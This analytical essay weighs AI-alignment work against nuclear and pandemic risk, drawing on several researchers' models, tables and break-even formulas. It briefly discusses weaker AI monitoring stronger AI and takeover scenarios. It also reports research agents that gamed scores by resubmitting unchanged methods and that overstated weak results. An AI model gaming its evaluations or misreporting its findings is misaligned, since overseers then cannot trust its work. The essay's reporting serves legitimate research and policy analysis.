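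Cotton-Barratt wanted to compare research aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with research aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). In his model, the ratio of their values is

[p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)].

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work the field will have done by the time it needs a solution. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios and one more for a different model.

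| Ratio | Median | Range | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 8 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 5 |
| Total work before the deadline, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 | 5 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 | 5 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. His colleagues thought AI was between a fifth and a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but by their estimates a unit of work on the early scenario was still about three times as valuable, because so few other people would have time to work on it.

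### Work that brings in more work

That calculation assumes that research done today doesn't affect how much research other people do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe this, so he also modelled the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially and all its growth comes from the work already in it. In that model, if someone adds 1 per cent to all the work done so far on a problem, the total stays 1 per cent higher permanently.

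With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase in total work is worth the same however large the total is, so its value doesn't depend on the deadline. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, thought that an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. If the whole field also grows a hundredfold in the meantime, those hundred hours are the same share of the total as the original hour was, so the extra hours are not a reason to prefer long timelines.

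In this model, the value of extra work depends on how much people have already done, since it is easier to add 1 per cent to a small field than to a large one. The ratio of the value of work on the soon scenario to that of work on the later one becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people should perhaps do more to prepare for AI that comes soon.

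Even that may be a lot to conclude from the estimates of five to eight colleagues. In the direct model, early-scenario work is worth 0.12 times as much as later work using the lowest estimates in the table, and 153 times as much using the highest. In the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Probably no single person held all the extreme views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the answer. He also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

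The estimates date from 2015, when "soon" meant before 2035. Several current forecasts put AGI well before 2035. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, work on the early scenario would be 15 times as valuable in the direct model and 3 times as valuable in the growth model. But a large field has grown up around today's language models since 2015, so the early scenario must be much less neglected than it was.

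Setting the probabilities equal also separates the effect of the deadline from how likely each deadline is. The threefold advantage remains in the growth model only because Cotton-Barratt treats the two scenarios as separate problems, each with its own research. If the same research helps with both, the work already done is the same for both, and the deadline makes no difference to the value of building up the field.

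### Three kinds of work as the deadline moves

The direct model fits a researcher who adds one more study to an existing body of work, and the growth model fits someone who recruits researchers. Neither fits work that has to happen in order. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each floor has to be finished before the next can be started. A research programme has serial depth if each result determines the next question, and so does the work of building an international body that governments trust.

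The table shows how the value of one more unit of each kind of work changes with the timeline. Figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The last row uses invented probabilities that the work finishes in time.

| Kind of work | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with logarithmic returns, total effort proportional to time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Work that makes the field permanently larger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
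| Long sequences of research or institution-building | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Crowding can also reduce the value of sequential work. If a larger field cuts the value of a finished programme to a quarter, the figure for 20 years becomes 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, which is still more than four times the figure for five years.

The fall to a quarter in the top row depends on the field starting from nothing and staying the same size. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If alignment research grows by 20 per cent a year whatever any one donor does, the total work done by year 20 will be about 15 times the total by year 5, and an extra year of work will be worth about a fifteenth as much. If the field doesn't grow but has already done the equivalent of ten years' work, the total will only double between years 5 and 20, from 15 years'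 worth to 30, and an extra year will be worth half as much.

Ord wrote his essay in 2014, when the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With about 25 years to go, he worried most about what he called nearsightedness, the risk that someone studying a distant danger might pick the wrong danger or approach, or do work that later researchers could do more easily with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on choosing a better direction was worth ten times as much. So he recommended a decade of mostly building up the field, followed by more direct research.

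Short timelines weaken both parts of that advice. Researchers who expect TAI in five years can experiment on systems that probably resemble it, which reduces nearsightedness, and growth has less time to produce benefits. Ord is less sure than most that the deadline is so close, though. By 2026 his median for TAI was 2038, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years away (*Broad Timelines*). He gave about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80 per cent of its value after allowing for that chance. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account.

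But he also pointed out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. In some cases this effect matters more than the chance of finishing too late. It is the same 1/x effect as in Cotton-Barratt's direct model.

### When success needs a minimum of preparation

Logarithmic returns imply that the earliest work is always the most valuable, which seems wrong for some problems. A half-finished method for aligning AI might not prevent a takeover, just as half a bridge doesn't get anyone across a river.

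Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use an S-shaped curve instead. They model a single funder who splits money between research and influence over AI developers. Both add to the world's preparedness, S, and the chance of success if AGI arrives is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where l sets how steep the curve is and S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives even odds. One more unit of preparedness adds lQ(1 − Q). If success means avoiding an existential catastrophe, Q is 1 − A, so the gain is lA(1 − A). For a given steepness, work is most valuable when A is 50 per cent, and much less so when the outcome is already nearly certain in either direction.

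The easy, medium and hard cases differ in both Q and l. The spending rates are rough averages for 2022 to 2030, expressed as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Steepness, l | Best spending rate, 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
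| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 35% | 6–8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were spending at most about 3 per cent a year at the time, less than the model's recommended rate in any of these cases. Shorter timelines raise the recommended rate at every level of difficulty, and raise it most when the problem is hard.

A high spending rate doesn't mean that the money achieves much. At the starting point, a unit of preparedness adds about 20 times as much to the chance of success in the easy case as in the hard one. With a 2030 median, the funder should still spend fastest in the hard case, because there is little reason to save money for a time after AGI has arrived. But compared with spending a steady 4 per cent a year, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 39 per cent in the medium case and only 12 per cent in the hard one. (These are proportional improvements, so a 10 per cent chance would become about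 14 per cent or 11 per cent.)

With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in the starting budget would add the same amount to the funder's score, a discounted chance of success. In Cook and Corlouer's results, the gains grow instead. With their standard inputs, raising the budget from 1 to 10 per cent of its actual size adds 0.05 to the score, going from 10 per cent to the full budget adds 0.23, and multiplying the full budget by ten adds 0.35. An extra dollar still does less in a large budget than in a moderate one, but its value falls more slowly than it would with logarithmic returns, so a longer timeline would reduce that value less than Cotton-Barratt's direct model implies.

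An S-shaped curve can reverse the usual effect of a short deadline. If the problem is so hard that five years of work would leave the field on the flat bottom of the curve, while 20 years would bring it to the steep part, an extra unit of work is more valuable on the long timeline. Someone who expects AI soon might then do best to save money for the less likely case that it comes late. Cook and Corlouer found that saving was only occasionally the right choice. It required a very low chance of success now (0.1 per cent in their example), steep gains within reach over the next few decades and a low discount rate. Influence over AI developers also had to stay affordable or matter little.

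The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted thinking about some of them for only five minutes. It doesn't properly account for research that other people would do anyway, which the two consider its biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines. More than half of their estimate of the movement's money was Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth, and his company FTX collapsed the following month. The spending rates are therefore out of date, but the shape of the curve is still a useful alternative to Cotton-Barratt's.

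### How the timeline changes AI risk

AI transition risk, A, is probably higher on short timelines, partly for lack of research. Forethought also expects that if AI can do its own research soon, it will improve faster from then on than if that happens later. AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest and is likely to be the first of these that AI automates, so if AI starts speeding up its own progress early, the gains will probably be rapid. Early arrival would also suggest that each improvement is fairly easy to make, which points to rapid progress too.

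The most promising ways of preventing AI takeover use trusted, weaker AI systems to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones. Rapid progress makes this harder, because the weaker system can't do this reliably if the next generation is too far ahead of it. Rapid progress also leaves governments and companies less time to react.

The main counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe. Developers first train it on human writing, which teaches it a great deal about human values and so makes it easier to train to act on them. It would be much harder to get human goals into a system that had learned everything by trying to win games like StarCraft. If TAI comes soon, developers will probably build it the way they build today's systems, but in 20 years they may have switched to a less safe method. Forethought takes this argument seriously but still thinks the overall risk is quite likely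 to be lower on longer timelines.

It gives no figures for how much lower. It also compares worlds in which AI arrives at different times for different reasons, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone delayed AI. If AI arrived late because it was hard to improve, progress would tend to be slow later too. If governments halted development for ten years, researchers would have more time, but progress could be just as fast once development resumed, or faster if chips had piled up.

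In the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, the change in A may matter less than the change in how much an extra researcher-year achieves. In the example with 100 researchers, suppose that a fifth of their failures end in existential catastrophe. A is then 16.5 per cent with five years and 13.5 per cent with 20. The longer timeline reduces A by less than a fifth but makes an extra researcher-year only a quarter as effective. That drop in effectiveness depends on the logarithmic curve. In a linear model like the one in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, every year of research removes the same amount of risk, however long the timeline.

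### The value of the future that AI safety work protects

The comparison so far has treated every future without an existential catastrophe as equally valuable. Forethought argues that the value of preventing AI takeover also depends on how good the future would otherwise be, which could vary with the timeline. Assuming that AI doesn't take over, Mia and Will multiplied the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure for each of their three dates for fully automated AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045).

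They found that the future is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more if the deadline is 2035 rather than 2027. The table shows how many times more likely each success is on the 2035 timeline.

| Success | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| No other catastrophe | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| People with good enough values have power | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| They reason well and bargain successfully | 1.10 | 1.21 |
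| All four | 1.31 | 1.56 |

Forethought attributes the lower value of the 2027 future mainly to extreme concentration of power, but the row for that failure accounts for fairly little of the difference. The two rows about values and reasoning account for more. Will gives some weight to the idea that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values, and he thinks such people are most likely to have power on the 2035 timeline. He was particularly unsure of his estimates for reasoning and bargaining.

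The estimates also make the 2035 future 58 to 93 per cent more valuable than the 2045 one, largely because China is more likely to lead in AI by 2045, which both estimators expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely. The 93 per cent figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Correcting this lowers the figure to about 75 per cent.

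Mia and Will thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future look best. They consider the general point more important than the numbers. That caution seems right, since multiplying four guesses can easily produce a 30 per cent difference.

On these estimates, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 per cent more there than in the 2035 scenario, before allowing for how likely each scenario is. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders may not, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, which would make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. With more time, funders could build up these organisations gradually and might eventually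 pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought therefore suggests that, within a range of 2 to 10 years, people doing direct work focus on shorter timelines and funders on longer ones.

It made this recommendation in January 2026, almost two years before the end of 2027. By November, little more than a year remained, so a researcher who needs six months to learn the subject would now spend nearly half of that time learning it.

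On any given timeline, the value of the future, V, cancels out of the comparison between AI safety and nuclear work, because removing all non-AI risk is worth N(1 − A)V and removing all AI risk is worth A(1 − N)V. V matters only when averaging over several possible timelines. If the future is worth more when TAI comes in 2035, that scenario should get more weight than its probability alone implies. The extra weight slightly favours nuclear and pandemic work compared with a forecast dominated by 2027, because later TAI leaves more years of exposure to those risks.

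### Can AI do the research?

AI systems might do some of the alignment research themselves, which could let the field do much more work in the same number of years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised this possibility, noting that AI models already contribute to the development of their successors.

Later in the year, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested it on ten known problems, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small AI model, ran the training for about half an hour and received a score on several public tests. It then tried again, using what the other copies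 had learned.

The automated researchers reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that they closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for methods from six experienced human researchers.

That comparison favours the AI more than it appears to. The 28 people spent up to eight hours each developing an idea, but they couldn't test it and try again. The automated researchers were able to do so, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The difference in cost may be more informative, since an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the people earned $150.

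They also ran a test closer to what a company would need, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only those ten problems, so the early version could still have been much worse in other ways.

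Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse when the task had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running on that model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

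The agents did all the programming without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

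Two papers are a very small sample, neither result came from a dedicated alignment project, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A further test with GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions, had nearly all the same problems. Developers have released stronger models since, so the results may understate what AI can do now. But Chen and colleagues' study also used Opus 4.8, so the contrast between the two studies probably comes from the task, because the model was good at raising a score but bad at deciding what was worth measuring.

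Alignment research depends heavily on that kind of judgement. Researchers can't give a very powerful AI the chance to seize control just to see whether it does, so they have to use indirect tests and decide how much these reveal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could make serious mistakes in this research even if it isn't trying to sabotage it. Developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of the same model may also miss the same errors, so a hundred studies that agree could be hardly more reliable than one.

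Chen and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

If AI can do only the measurable part of alignment research, the field can speed up only until it is limited by how fast people do the rest. Suppose half the work is measurable and AI can do it in almost no time. Researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, and the field moves twice as fast. Five years allow as much research as ten would have at the old pace, which in the example raises the chance of success from 17 to 25 per cent. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work, the field would move ten times as fast.

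AI help with research doesn't necessarily make an extra year of human work less valuable. Suppose returns to research are logarithmic. If AI doubles every researcher's output, the extra year adds twice as much to a total that is twice as large, so its value is unchanged. But if AI doubles the total by doing the same research on its own, without making people more productive, the extra year loses half its value. AI help therefore lowers the value of people who would do what AI already does well much more than that of people who can design good tests or judge whether the results mean anything.

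Short timelines also leave less time to use this help. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, there is little time between AI that can do good alignment research and superintelligence. Such a period could be valuable. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the discounted chance of success rises by 56 per cent if a funder knows a year in advance that AGI is coming and can spend a fifth of the money in that year. They assumed that money would buy very little research that late, and AI that can do good research could make the gain larger. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. If he is right, the period between AI that can do good alignment research and superintelligence could last for years.

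Chen and colleagues worry that even then, alignment may progress more slowly than AI's other abilities. Their experiments took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to study it. Most short timelines already assume that AI speeds up the development of AI, so only faster alignment research can make the deadline easier to meet. Faster research that people can't check might make matters worse, because a company could release a system it would otherwise have held back, wrongly believing it was safe.

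## Finding the timeline length at which the other risks rival AI

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the future, and engineered pandemics add about 0.03 percentage points of risk a year. The break-even timeline is the number of years AI would have to take to arrive for the accumulated pandemic risk to match the risk from AI. It is simplest to calculate for whole risks, as though we could eliminate either one. A more practical version compares how much one more unit of effort would reduce each risk.

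### Comparing whole risks

Removing all non-AI risk before the transition gains N(1 − A), and removing all AI transition risk gains A(1 − N). The two gains are equal when N = A. With a constant yearly hazard, N grows to match A after

T = −ln(1 − A) / h

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If A is small, this is close to A/h.

The table shows our own calculations of the break-even timeline in years. In the first three rows, we spread Ord's risk estimates for the century evenly across its years. In the last, we use a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, in the middle of the range that Ajeya Cotra's estimate for biology would imply if most of the danger fell in the next ten years.

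| Non-AI hazard | Per year | A = 1% | A = 10% | A = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 1,000 | 10,500 | 36,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 30 | 310 | 1,050 |
| Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks | 0.088% | 11 | 120 | 405 |
| Higher hazard | 0.2% | 5 | 53 | 178 |

The figure of 10,500 years shows how far apart Ord's two estimates are. It isn't a forecast, since the chance of nuclear war won't stay the same for that long. If AI is 20 years away, his estimate for nuclear war gives an N of 0.02 per cent, so AI is 500 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. No published forecast puts AI far enough away for the two risks to be equal.

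Engineered pandemics come much closer to rivalling AI. Someone who puts AI risk at 1 per cent and expects transformative AI in the late 2050s should consider the two about equally dangerous. The timeline in the third row is even shorter, but biosecurity projects can't reduce most of the extra risks that row includes.

### Comparing one more unit of effort

No donor can remove a whole risk. Suppose one more unit of effort would remove a small share of AI risk, and the same effort would remove m times as large a share of non-AI risk. The two uses are then worth the same when

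m × N(1 − A) = A(1 − N),

which gives a break-even timeline of

T = ln(1 + A / [m(1 − A)]) / h.

With A at 10 per cent and Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, an effectiveness multiple of 10 lowers the break-even timeline from 310 years to 33, and a multiple of 30 lowers it to 11.

A new project's lead time is simply added to the result. If a pandemic project with a multiple of 30 takes three years to start working, it breaks even at 14 years. (Here m has to describe the share it removes of the risk that remains once it is running.)

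People usually have a forecast already and want to know how effective a project would have to be. The table rearranges the formula to give the multiple at which non-AI work equals AI safety work, with A at 10 per cent and no lead time.

| Timeline | Nuclear war, Ord | Engineered pandemics, Ord | Hazard of 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2,200 | 65 | 11 |
| 10 years | 1,100 | 33 | 5.5 |
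| 20 years | 560 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 50 years | 220 | 6.5 | 1.1 |

If someone's timeline is a range of dates, its mean is roughly the figure to compare with the break-even, as long as A is about the same in every scenario. The forecaster in the earlier example had a median of 5 years but a mean of 18.5. With a multiple of 20, engineered pandemics break even at about 16 years, so this person should slightly prefer the pandemic project even though they think AI will probably arrive long before then.

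### Does biosecurity clear the bar?

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra made one of the few public comparisons that have all the necessary parts. She put existential risk at roughly 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. She still suggested that many generalists in AI safety and policy (people who are good at things like operations, analysis and writing) should probably switch to biosecurity.

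Dividing the first range by the second gives multiples of about 7 to 30. The multiples required by the ledger are somewhat higher, about 8 to 43, because people who escape a pandemic still have to survive AI. The biology estimate already accounts for short timelines, so reducing it again for that reason would count them twice.

Cotra didn't estimate a multiple, but she gave reasons to think it is large. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected than AI safety and had plenty of fairly straightforward projects that could solve a large part of the problem, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She thought projects like these were much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

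Neglect alone could account for much of the multiple. With logarithmic returns, if biosecurity were a tenth the size of AI safety and about as difficult, m would be around 10. That would meet the lowest threshold implied by her estimates, but not the middle of the range.

The multiple also depends on the person. Cotra expected the switch to suit engineers and natural scientists, and people who want technical problems with clear feedback but aren't a good fit for machine learning research. A mechanical engineer who would otherwise write policy briefs on AI might easily have a multiple of 30, while an experienced alignment researcher with no background in biology could have a multiple below 1.

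She also thought her comparison somewhat favoured AI, though not hugely, because better biodefences would also help against an AI that used a pathogen to take over. The effect could be larger than she suggests. The midpoints of her ranges, 25 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for biology, require a multiple of about 17. If a tenth of AI takeovers would fail without a pathogen, biodefences would also address another 2.5 percentage points of risk, and the required multiple would fall to about 6. But an AI might try another route if biodefences blocked that one, so the share of takeovers that depend on a pathogen may be much smaller than a tenth.

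Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replied that comparing extinction percentages leaves out much of what AI work could achieve, such as making a good future better, preventing enormous suffering or stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. He also favoured a general rule of working on whatever will most shape the future once it exists, particularly if it might exist soon.

Cotra accepted that people who care about these things and are well suited to working on them have a stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she pointed out that the vast majority of generalists in AI were working on takeover or ordinary misuse, and she thought it was fair to compare that work with biosecurity.

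Lifland's objection would matter a great deal for the people it applies to, because the value of the future cancels out of the comparison only if neither kind of work changes it. Suppose a future without an AI catastrophe would, on average, be only half as good as it could be, and that AI work reduces this shortfall by the same proportion as it reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the middle of Cotra's ranges, the multiple that biosecurity needs then rises from about 17 to about 67. But someone whose job is to stop chatbots from helping with cyberattacks probably does little to reduce that shortfall, so a multiple of 17 is closer to right for them.

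David Thorstad objects that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology. If the true risk is a tenth of the figure Cotra used, the bar rises to between roughly 80 and 430, and few generalists could expect to do that much more good by switching.

### How the two edges combine

So far m has stayed fixed as the timeline changed, but it should change too, because the deadline affects how much an extra unit of alignment work achieves. If returns are logarithmic and total effort is proportional to time, moving the transition from 20 years away to 5 makes a unit of alignment work about four times as valuable. The same move cuts exposure to other risks to a quarter. Together, these effects make non-AI work about a sixteenth as valuable relative to alignment work as it was at 20 years.

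So a multiple estimated for a 20-year timeline doesn't apply to a 5-year one. Suppose a pandemic project has a multiple of 30 when AI is 20 years away. With five years left and A unchanged, its multiple is 7.5, while the multiple it needs to match AI safety has risen to 65. Someone who forgot to adjust m would think AI safety was about twice as good as the project, when it is nearly nine times as good.

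With logarithmic returns, the adjustment moves the break-even timeline to the geometric mean of its old value and the timeline for which m was estimated. If m was estimated for a 20-year timeline, the break-even rises from 11 years to about 15 when m is 30, and falls from 33 to about 26 when m is 10. The break-even therefore varies less with m, but the relative value of the two kinds of work changes faster on either side of it.

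The answer changes with the shape of the returns. The table shows what happens under different shapes when the transition moves from 20 years away to 5 and A stays roughly fixed. The last row uses the invented completion chances from the earlier example of research whose steps have to happen in order (90 per cent with 20 years, 5 per cent with 5).

| Returns to alignment work | Value of one more unit | Relative value of non-AI work |
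|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 4 times as high | A sixteenth |
| Linear, or work that permanently enlarges the field | Unchanged | A quarter |
| Success proportional to the square of total work | A quarter | Unchanged |
| Long sequences of research | An eighteenth | 4.5 times as high |

For the two effects to offset each other, alignment work has to lose value at least as fast as the years of exposure disappear. That requires alignment work to have increasing returns or to mostly fail if rushed. Someone choosing between a ten-year research programme and a mask stockpile that could be ready next year should then lean further towards the masks as the timeline gets shorter. Non-AI work gains less from a shorter timeline if it is slow too. With 5 years to go instead of 20, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate has 2 covered years instead of 17, an 8.5-fold fall. Its value relative to the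 research programme therefore only about doubles.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the S-shaped curve doesn't offset the loss of exposure, even though extra alignment work achieves little on the flat part at the bottom. Success means avoiding an existential catastrophe, so at the bottom of the curve AI almost certainly ruins the future. Preventing a nuclear war achieves just as little in that case, because the survivors would lose their future to AI anyway. Both gains contain the factor 1 − A, which cancels, so the relative value of non-AI work is proportional to T/A. A short timeline reduces T and probably raises A, and both changes favour alignment work.

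The S-curve can offset the loss of exposure if humanity usually survives a failure to solve alignment. Suppose only a fifth of failures end in existential catastrophe, and the chance of solving alignment is 2 per cent with five years and 9 per cent with 20. An extra unit of alignment work is then about a quarter as valuable with five years as with 20. Exposure to nuclear war and pandemics also falls to about a quarter, so the relative value of the two kinds of work hardly changes.

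### What a year's delay is worth

A government or an AI company may be able to change the arrival date itself. Delaying the transition by a year lowers A by some amount, a, and adds one more year of the non-AI hazard. Humanity's chance of getting through both goes up if

a > h(1 − A).

Bostrom attributes a rule of the same form to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

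*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* contains a simple version of this calculation. It starts from a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This lies between perhaps 90 per cent with no alignment research and Ord's 10 per cent, which assumes that humanity makes a serious effort. In this model, each further year of research removes one percentage point of risk, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. A year of waiting adds only about 0.003 percentage points of state risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters, so it reduces AI risk by about 300 times as much as it increases these other risks.

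The calculation makes the first year of delay look even better. With A at 50 per cent, the factor 1 − A halves the risk added by waiting, so the first year removes over 600 times as much risk as it adds. But the same essay's suggestion that humanity could wait 1,000 years without much accumulated state risk doesn't fit its model. AI risk would reach zero after 50 years, and the other 950 would add about 3 percentage points of risk without reducing AI risk any further.

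The estimate of one point a year is much less certain than the 0.003. The essay's guess is that a growing number of researchers and increasingly relevant experiments will roughly cancel out diminishing returns. It adds that even uneven progress has a linear average. This is true of any curve, but someone deciding about next year needs the slope at that point. In the logarithmic example with 100 researchers, where a fifth of failures are existential catastrophes, an extra year lowers A by about 0.43 points after five years and by 0.11 after 20.

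Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks add up to about 8 per cent a century, nearly as much as his 10 per cent for AI. The essay classes these as step risks from new technologies and presents them as the best argument for hurrying AI, because humanity would have to survive only AI if it came first, but all of them if it came last. Spread evenly over the century, they raise the risk added by a year's delay from 0.003 percentage points to 0.09.

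| What an extra year adds | Hazard | Smallest fall in A that justifies waiting, with A at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| State risks only | 0.003 points | 0.003 points |
| State risks and Ord's other human-made risks | 0.09 points | 0.08 points |
| The same, with engineered pandemics ten times as likely | 0.40 points | 0.36 points |

Delay passes the second test under both the linear guess and the logarithmic example. In the third row, AI has already made progress in biology ten times faster, and the risk rises with scientific progress. Halting AI development would leave existing AI systems in use, so each extra year would carry the higher risk. Delay still passes easily under the linear guess. Under the logarithmic example, it narrowly passes after five years of research and fails after 20.

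An even spread may overstate the harm of a short delay, for the reason Open Philanthropy gave. The essay suggests slowing the other dangerous technologies at the same time, so that a delay gives alignment researchers more time without changing the order in which the dangers arrive, though it says this would take a great deal of international cooperation.

### An extra year or two

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic asked for a delay of about this size. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. Today's models can do these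 things, so he thinks researchers now have something useful to study.

Amodei didn't say how large the reduction would be. Suppose two years would cut A from 10 to 5 per cent. On Ord's broader figures, the other risks would lower the chance of survival by about 0.16 percentage points during the wait, roughly a thirtieth of the five-point gain. If engineered pandemics were ten times as likely, the loss would be about 0.7 points, a seventh of the gain. So a two-year delay is worth it even under quite pessimistic assumptions about the other risks, provided researchers achieve something like what Amodei expects.

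In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

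These measures would delay AI by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60 to 90 day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. On Ord's figures, a five-month delay would add less than 0.04 percentage points of risk from the other sources. If each year of delay reduces AI risk by one point, five months would reduce it by about 0.4 points, which is well worth having but wouldn't greatly reduce a 10 per cent risk.

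Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on the research, and that a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. At the higher hazard in the table, a ten-year slowdown adds almost 4 percentage points of non-AI risk. That could still be worthwhile if it cuts A from 20 per cent to 2, but the other risks are no longer negligible. The longer governments expect to hold AI back, the more it is worth spending to reduce the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, because lowering them makes it safer to wait.

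A delay can also raise A. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Or a pause could come too early, and people who saw no benefit from it might refuse another one later, when it would help more. If a pause has a 70 per cent chance of lowering A by 5 points and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by 10, it lowers A by half a point on average, which is less than the risk added by two years at the higher hazard.

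### Bostrom's shorter waits

The best delay is much shorter in Bostrom's own models than in this version of the ledger, mainly because he counts the lives of people who exist today. In his simplest model, about 2.5 per cent of them die each year, so the average person has another 40 years to live. A successful launch of superintelligence would cut the annual death rate to about 0.07 per cent, which would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching now gives people a longer average life than never launching, as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

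If people can instead choose when to launch, the best waiting time in his model is

t = (1/r) × ln[A₀(d₀ + r) / (d₀ − d₁)],

where A₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and d₀ and d₁ are the death rates before and after. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately.

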